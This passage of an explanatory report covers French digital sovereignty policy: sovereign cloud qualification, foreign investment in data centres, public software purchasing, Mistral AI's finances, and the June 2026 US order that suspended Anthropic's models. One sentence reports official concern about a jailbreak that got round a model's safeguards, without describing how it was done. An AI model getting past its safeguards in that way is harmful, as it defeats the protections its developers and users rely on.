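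A deputy also warned in November 2025, in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, that approving S3NS and Bleu, a similar venture built on Microsoft technology, could hold back a truly sovereign cloud because buyers would choose the familiar American tools and believe the problem solved. Le Hénanff counts hybrid services among the sovereign offers she wants to develop. Strubel sees a side benefit in them, since European engineers learn to master American technology, but he adds that this is no reason to stop building alternatives. The deputy will be right if S3NS takes customers from OVH rather than from Amazon, but S3NS has held the qualification for too short a time to tell.

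### Investors, operators and the €109 billion

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the government announced €109 billion of private investment. Le Hénanff presents this investment as a way to build a French data centre industry and gain autonomy. When deputies object that much of the money is foreign, she answers with her distinction between investor and operator.

Chatelain tested this in January with a project in Isère, her constituency in the Alps. A company she described as French, though based in Ireland, had bought the land, and Emirati investors were paying for the machines. Le Hénanff replied that foreign funding does not place data under foreign law, and that SecNumCloud protects sensitive data even in an American-financed data centre. Chatelain answered that the Emirati company would own the machines, so it was more than a distant shareholder.

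An investor that owns a data centre's processors has more power than a fund that only finances the building. The investor decides who may use the processors and at what price, even if a French company runs the site and no foreign court can obtain the data. SecNumCloud protects the centre's customers, but it does not guarantee that any of them will be French.

An Amazon data centre in France fails Le Hénanff's own test, because Amazon operates it and is subject to American law. Nicolas Bonnet, a Green deputy, made this point in January about services run by the American technology giants. Le Hénanff responded by defending American investment, and Chatelain told her she had missed the question. Le Gall noted that Microsoft France's director of legal affairs told the Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that data in the company's French centres would never go to the US government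 without France's agreement. According to the Assemblée nationale, another deputy raised the same objection to Amazon's European "sovereign" cloud, since US surveillance law still applies to it.

In May, Chatelain objected that the computing power of Amazon's centre serves the Americans, so her concern was not only about data. She also feared that foreign companies would take up so much electricity and capacity that European ones would be shut out, and asked what safeguards would reserve a share for them. Le Hénanff named no safeguards, but argued that France needs large investments to create the industry and that the centres bring local taxes and jobs, with jobs expected to rise from 48,000 in 2024 to 100,000 by 2030.

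Le Hénanff gave the most detailed public breakdown of the €109 billion in investment. About €90 billion is for data centres, including €50 billion from MGX, an Emirati fund. She also listed Amazon, the Swedish company Evroc, France's Iliad, and Data4 with its Canadian owner, Brookfield. Citing a United Nations report, she said investors had committed €69 billion so far, including €25 billion for data centres. Five sites will get a grid connection in three or four years, compared with the usual ten.

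The list mixes investors, such as MGX, with companies that run data centres or cloud services themselves, such as Amazon and Iliad. It therefore does not show how much of the €109 billion is sovereign, because that depends on who operates each centre, who owns its machines and who its main customers are. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) reports the inquiry's finding that non-European companies account for more than 90% of the power reserved for French data centre projects. In January, Le Hénanff had called talk of massive American investment in French data centres "disinformation". The 90% figure does not directly refute her, because it includes Emirati and Canadian companies and counts reservations for centres that may never be built. But it makes her claim that the investment will bring autonomy hard to defend unless European users are guaranteed access.

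### The health data platform

The national health data platform's move away from Microsoft Azure is the state's clearest attempt to leave an American provider. The platform, which gives researchers access to French medical data, had long relied on Azure. On 23 April 2026, it chose Scaleway, the Iliad group's cloud company, as the replacement, and Amiel said the move would be complete between the end of 2026 and early 2027.

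The change removes the operator-level legal risk and weakens the common argument that American services perform better. The inquiry's report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), describes the Microsoft period as a failure on every count, from data protection to performance. It attributes the eventual move away from Microsoft to firmer management.

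The platform is among the bodies that article 31 covers, but Scaleway's *SecNumCloud* describes the company as still working towards the qualification. French ownership satisfies much of the legal test, but the technical and operational tests matter just as much for medical records. If the qualification is late, the platform will have left Microsoft for a provider that ANSSI has not yet approved for such data.

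### What the purchasing figures count

Amiel gave the inquiry three percentages that seem to contradict each other. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | Public cloud purchases in 2025 that went to sovereign offers | Amiel did not define "sovereign" |
| 90% | State spending on office software that goes to non-European companies, mainly Microsoft | The total behind it is unclear |
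| 54% | Software that the state and local authorities bought through Ugap in 2025 from French or European publishers | The count treats VMware as European |

Amiel's 62% figure was probably based on a looser definition of "sovereign" than SecNumCloud qualification. Le Hénanff's ministry told Duby-Muller that public bodies bought €84 million of cloud services through Ugap in 2025, up from €52 million in 2024, and that 69% of the 2025 total went to European operators. Only €22 million went to offers with the SecNumCloud qualification, up from €20 million. The qualified share therefore fell from about 38% to 26%, and qualified offers accounted for only €2 million of the €32 million in growth.

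These purchases predate the decree on article 31, so 2026 will be the first fair test of the obligation. The ministry had also told Latombe, in *Application de la doctrine Cloud au centre de l'État*, that qualified French providers had received more than €55 million in orders through the state's public cloud contract, but it didn't say over what period. But at a round table of cloud providers in April, the Assemblée nationale heard that European companies' share of the wider cloud market had fallen from 27% in 2017 to 15%.

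Amiel said the state spends €368 million on office software, out of a total digital budget of €4.2 billion. That is more than the €361 million the inquiry's summary gives for all central state software, so it presumably includes equipment such as computers. The 90% figure is still a useful sign of where the dependence is deepest.

When Chatelain challenged the 54%, Le Hénanff replied that the observatory's questionnaire would help to identify dependencies better. In the inquiry's later report, Chatelain estimated that public administrations spend €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European companies, and that alternatives could already replace €1 billion of it. This estimate is more useful to a buyer than the 54%, because it separates replaceable spending from the rest.

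### The September 2026 pact

The pact of 10 September starts with some of the hardest products to replace. Its first working groups cover office suites for administrations, AI tools that test systems for weaknesses, and software to secure critical infrastructure, according to numerique.gouv.fr. Dinum leads the work for an initial three years and can change or stop a group if it produces little. Industry signatories include Numeum and Hexatrust, which represent digital and cybersecurity companies.

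To join, a company must have its head office and industrial capacity in France and must not depend on extraterritorial rules. These conditions are narrower than the European preference Le Hénanff defends in Brussels, because they exclude a German supplier with no French base. The last condition could also be a problem for S3NS if Dinum considers American export controls, which could stop Google's updates, as well as access to data.

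Le Hénanff called the pact a "decisive step". It lets companies help define what the state needs and test their products with the state, but it gives them no privileged access to public contracts.

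## Mistral and the case for European AI suppliers

A sovereign cloud service gives a ministry a protected place to store and process its data. To use AI, the ministry also needs a model, the trained program that produces answers. Few European companies make models that can compete with American and Chinese ones, and the French state has turned to Mistral AI.

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. They had worked for large American technology companies and expected a handful of them to dominate the market. Mensch, the chief executive, testified under oath to the inquiry on 12 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said the company had 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion, and was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. It was spending about the same amount on research and development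 in 2026. France provides about 30% of its revenue and Europe as a whole 75%.

Mistral runs models on its own servers and charges by the token, a fragment of a word or image. One model costs €1 per million tokens it reads and €3 per million it writes. Mistral also installs its software on customers' machines for a licence fee, and it publishes open models that anyone can download, modify and keep running whatever happens to the company.

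In late 2026, Mistral's models are weaker than the best public ones, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open ones, which are Chinese. Mensch called Mistral one of the leaders in open models.

### What the French state buys

Since autumn 2025, the government has been rolling out an AI assistant for ministries that uses Mistral's models. Outscale, a French cloud company, hosts it on SecNumCloud-qualified infrastructure. Amiel told the inquiry in May that 10,000 officials were testing it and that all ministries would get it during the year, according to the Assemblée nationale. He wanted to move quickly because officials were already using free consumer chatbots without permission. He said the state would lose the battle before starting it if it didn't offer something as good.

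The government later promised a single sovereign assistant for all public employees by the end of 2026. In July, Antoine Valentin, a deputy of the right-wing Union des droites pour la République, complained in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* that the government had not said where it would host this version. He asked Le Hénanff whether a tool on non-sovereign infrastructure could still count as sovereign. Her own argument about foreign law implies that it could not if an American company operated the servers.

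Mistral also works for the armed forces. Mensch said the company advises them on how reliable its tools are but claims no say in how the tools are used, because the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. He considered it unthinkable to let Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, scan the French army's code.

These contracts are still a small part of the business. Mensch estimated from memory that public bodies account for 20% of Mistral's software revenue, and French ones for 10%. He said the company deploys its tools on a much larger scale in Luxembourg's central administration than in France. If Mistral met its revenue target and the French share held, French public bodies would pay it about €100 million a year, a little over 2% of Le Hénanff's €4.3 billion figure for public digital purchases.

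### The argument from orders

Le Hénanff's case for supporting companies like Mistral follows from her second requirement, building alternatives. A country can leave a foreign supplier only if it has an alternative, and that alternative needs customers to survive. Public grants help a company start, but she gives priority to orders, so she wants the state to buy from French and European companies early, and she wants large private companies to buy from them too.

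Mensch made a similar argument and explained more fully why orders matter. A company that knows who will buy its tokens for the next five or seven years can borrow against those contracts and build data centres before its competitors do. If European companies lack such contracts, American companies, which can afford to invest ahead of demand, will take the available electricity. He wanted governments to concentrate their purchases on AI, where Europe has something to sell, rather than scatter subsidies. A one-year trial with a ministry does little for such a supplier because no bank will finance a data centre based on it.

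*Synthese rapport commission denquete NUMERIQUE*, the summary of the inquiry's report, supports this reading of American success. It attributes the financing of US digital companies to public orders, a unified market and venture capital, and calls public purchasing in Europe "still poorly mobilised".

Mensch put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which he considers a competitive size, at $50 billion over five years. The French state's entire digital purchasing over the same period would come to €21.5 billion, roughly half of that. If the CAC 40 companies moved a tenth of their €47 billion a year to European suppliers, the amount would exceed what all public buyers together could provide.

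Le Hénanff's argument therefore depends on private orders, and when Chatelain asked about redirecting them, her only answer was "Je choisis la French Tech", a programme that has existed since 2023. In the public sector, the programme has ambassadors in each ministry who look for suitable French products, and the government also organises meetings between suppliers and public buyers. She said buyers must lose the habit of taking the cheap product off the shelf. These measures make French suppliers easier to find but don't cover the cost of switching, which is what Cigref's members objected to.

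Prices may influence these companies more than appeals to sovereignty do. According to the Assemblée nationale, Cigref's representatives told the inquiry that price rises were a major concern for their members and that they had commissioned a second Asterès study on the increases expected up to 2031. A finance director who expects licence prices to rise sharply has a reason to look at alternatives regardless of geopolitics.

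Mistral's own sales also raise doubt about whether large companies wait for the state to buy first. Mensch estimates that private customers, including BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies, Stellantis and the shipping company CMA CGM, already provide about 80% of Mistral's software revenue. He said customers report returns well above what they spend, and that some customer service teams do a task in a fifth of the time. These figures come from the seller, but they suggest that a useful product can win private orders without much government help.

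Europe could face a large bill for imported AI, but Mensch's figures are no guide to its size. He predicted that in three or four years European employers would spend the equivalent of 10% of their wage bill on AI, about €1 trillion a year, and that this money would leave Europe if they bought American models. Later in the hearing he assumed €10,000 a year for each of 400 million people and arrived at €8 trillion. The correct product is €4 trillion, and many of the 400 million are children or pensioners.

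### Raising more than €100 million

Orders take years to build up, and a growing company needs capital in the meantime. Le Hénanff said France now finances young companies well. The number of French venture capital funds has tripled since the early 2010s, and more than 150 funds manage nearly €50 billion. She said European money is short in funding rounds above €100 million because Europeans save a lot but invest little of their savings in risky companies, national markets are fragmented, and the average European fund is too small.

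Mistral, like Sekoia, had to choose between American money and slower growth. Mensch said venture capital funds hold less than 30% of the company, and that he would gladly have taken money from European funds, but there were none. Part of the profit will therefore go to the United States.

Le Hénanff's remedies are mostly European. She pointed to two existing EU-level funds and suggested extending the Tibi initiative, a French scheme in which insurers commit money to approved technology funds. The scheme has raised about €15 billion. She also mentioned household savings and funded pensions, and hoped the 2027 presidential campaign would produce new ideas. Pension funds could make the largest difference, since they can commit money for decades, but France would have to change how it pays for retirement.

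Chatelain and Latombe also proposed that companies that have received public money should repay some of it if they are sold to American or other non-European buyers. Deputies had discussed this for the research tax credit during the 2026 budget debate. Le Hénanff rejected the idea, saying that the credit pays for particular research projects and carries no condition about who invests in the company. She cited the tyre maker Michelin, saying the credit had helped sustain the business against Chinese competitors, although its factory in Vannes had since closed.

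Michelin is a poor example, because nobody had sold the company abroad. A better argument for her position is that a repayment rule would lower the price a foreign buyer offers, so early investors would earn less and might put less money into French start-ups, which are already short of capital. The rule still has some justification, since taxpayers would otherwise finance research whose profits go to a foreign owner. Screening foreign investment, which she prefers, can stop a dangerous sale but does not recover public money when a harmless one goes ahead.

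### The American restriction of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two new models. According to DW, Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, while the company mostly limited Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Three days later it switched both off. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals.

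Americans also lost access to the models, although politicians in France described the US order as reserving them for Americans. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, and that Anthropic could not practically sort the users of a shared service by nationality. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards on Fable 5. By several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips.

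The exceptions followed nationality more closely. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to a preview version of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. After two weeks the US government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the restrictions began, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

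This was the "kill switch" that Amiel had described to the inquiry three weeks before the order. Storing data in France was no protection, because the order went to the company that made the model. Xavier Albertini, a deputy from Le Hénanff's party, told the National Assembly that tools in use all over Europe had stopped working overnight. But the damage was limited, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few companies can have come to depend on it. Losing a model would do far more harm to a hospital or bank that had relied on it in its daily work for a year.

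Le Hénanff expected the suspension to help Europe reduce its dependence, and Lescure gave deputies a similar answer. Albertini's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* includes both the question and his reply. Lescure called the decision a thunderclap that might backfire on the Americans, since it had led companies everywhere, including in the United States, to do without the model. But customers who distrust an American supplier still need an alternative.

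### Could a European supplier have filled the gap?

Albertini asked which sovereign solutions France could count on the next time a foreign power cut off access to AI. Lescure mentioned more investment and upcoming announcements at VivaTech but did not name a model.

A month before the restriction, Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's models could find all the software flaws credited to Mythos, and he accused an American competitor of marketing by fear. But others had already made those flaws public, and a flaw is easier to find once it is known to exist. And he testified before Anthropic released Mythos 5, so his testimony does not establish that Mistral could have replaced that model for ENISA.

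For office work such as summarising documents or drafting letters, Mistral could have served many customers. The ministries' assistant already runs on its models. Customers who needed the full ability of Fable 5 would probably have gone to OpenAI or Google. They could then have continued their work, but they would still have depended on companies subject to the government that had just issued the order.

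Computing capacity would have been another obstacle, because Mistral could not have served everyone if a large share of Europe's users had arrived in the same week. Mensch said customers were already asking for more tokens than they had planned to use, and that chips, memory and electricity were scarce. Mistral operates sites of 25 and 40 megawatts and hopes to reach one gigawatt by 2029.

Open models partly solve this problem, because customers can run them on machines they already have and nobody can switch the copies off. A downloaded Chinese model offers the same protection, so the case for a European one has to rest on other grounds. Mensch argued that models reflect their developers' choices, including which software libraries the models use when writing code and how secure that code is. A ministry can test for some of these choices but will not find them all. A European developer also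 answers to European courts, and paying it helps finance research in Europe.

### What France did in response

Public Sénat's *IA : La France a-t-elle les moyens de rattraper son retard ?* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI on 16 June, four days after the shutdown, and leaves open whether the timing was a coincidence. The sum is about two thirds of what Mistral alone planned to spend on research and development in 2026. Valentin, citing Stanford University's AI Index, put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, several hundred times the French sum. The money could help in selected areas but could not close the gap.

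Lecornu also announced that the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, would replace the American data analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. The interior ministry had signed its contract with Palantir in 2016, after the terrorist attacks in France, and the DGSI had started a project in 2019 to develop a replacement. According to Chatelain, the DGSI still renewed the contract only months before the May hearing. She pointed out that Germany had already chosen ChapsVision and asked why France was slower to buy a French product.

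Le Hénanff had avoided the question in May, saying that France honours its public contracts to the end and that her ministry does not interfere in the choices of others. Chatelain then asked whether a democracy could be content with its intelligence services using a tool from a company that publishes manifestos against European values. Le Hénanff replied that, put like that, the answer could only be no. When Chatelain followed up, Le Hénanff said she was not familiar with the matter and referred her to the interior ministry.

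The prime minister settled the matter less than four weeks later. ChapsVision can hardly have improved much in that time, so the obstacle was probably the lack of a political decision. This supports Chatelain's view that France sometimes has an alternative and does not use it. It also shows the limits of Le Hénanff's post, since she can promote French suppliers but cannot make another ministry buy from them.

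### Chips, investors and the Cour des comptes

Mistral itself depends on foreign suppliers. Asked whether Europe could compete in AI without non-European companies, Mensch said "obviously not". Mistral also has a very small stake in Campus IA, a planned data centre site at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Other backers include the American chip maker Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX. Separate parts of the site will supply Mistral and the large US cloud providers.

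Mensch responds that sovereignty is a matter of bargaining power. If Europe makes and exports some digital services rather than importing them all, it has something to withhold in a dispute and can negotiate. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for complete independence, but the bargaining power is small so far. If Mistral reached its target of €1 billion in revenue, its sales outside Europe would be about €250 million a year, and its American customers could easily find another supplier.

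Valentin also objected that Mistral's main investors are not European. If venture capital funds hold less than 30%, they cannot control the company even together. Chatelain asked whether Americans could buy Mistral tomorrow. Mensch said that the company turns down such offers and aims eventually to list on a stock exchange. The state's screening of foreign investment is a firmer safeguard, because Mensch's answer reflects the present management's intentions and a listing would let anyone buy shares.

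The Cour des comptes raised a different problem in its November 2025 review of the national AI strategy. Valentin quotes its report as saying that the government had barely acted on several essential priorities, including training and helping businesses to adopt AI, and that this risked putting France damagingly behind. This matters for the argument from orders because companies that have not learned to use AI will not buy much of it from Mistral or anyone else.

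Valentin added that the strategy had no national coordinator from July 2025 to March 2026. He attributed this finding to the same report, which came out too early to cover the whole period. Le Hénanff was in office for about five of those eight months.

### The strategy in November 2026

At the Senate hearing on 4 November 2026, Le Hénanff described France's "third way" in AI as sustainable, inclusive and sovereign. Public Sénat reported that she again called for a European preference, with public purchasing to support French digital companies. Senators questioned her about the environmental footprint of data centres, regional inequality and cyberattacks.

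The meaning of the "third way" changed over the year. In May she used it for a set of European values, such as transparency and putting people at the centre of technology. In June Lescure used it for regulation that would be neither absent nor chaotic. By November it included refusing to depend on American and Chinese models, which is a harder promise to keep because it requires European models that people want to use.

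Mistral's practices lend some support to Le Hénanff's case on sustainability. The company trains its newest models in France, where nuclear power provides about 70% of electricity, and it published an analysis of its models' environmental impact with Ademe, the state's ecological transition agency. The nearest test of her case on sovereignty is the assistant for public employees. Amiel worried in May that the state would build tools nobody used, and officials will return to the chatbots on their phones if they find the assistant worse.
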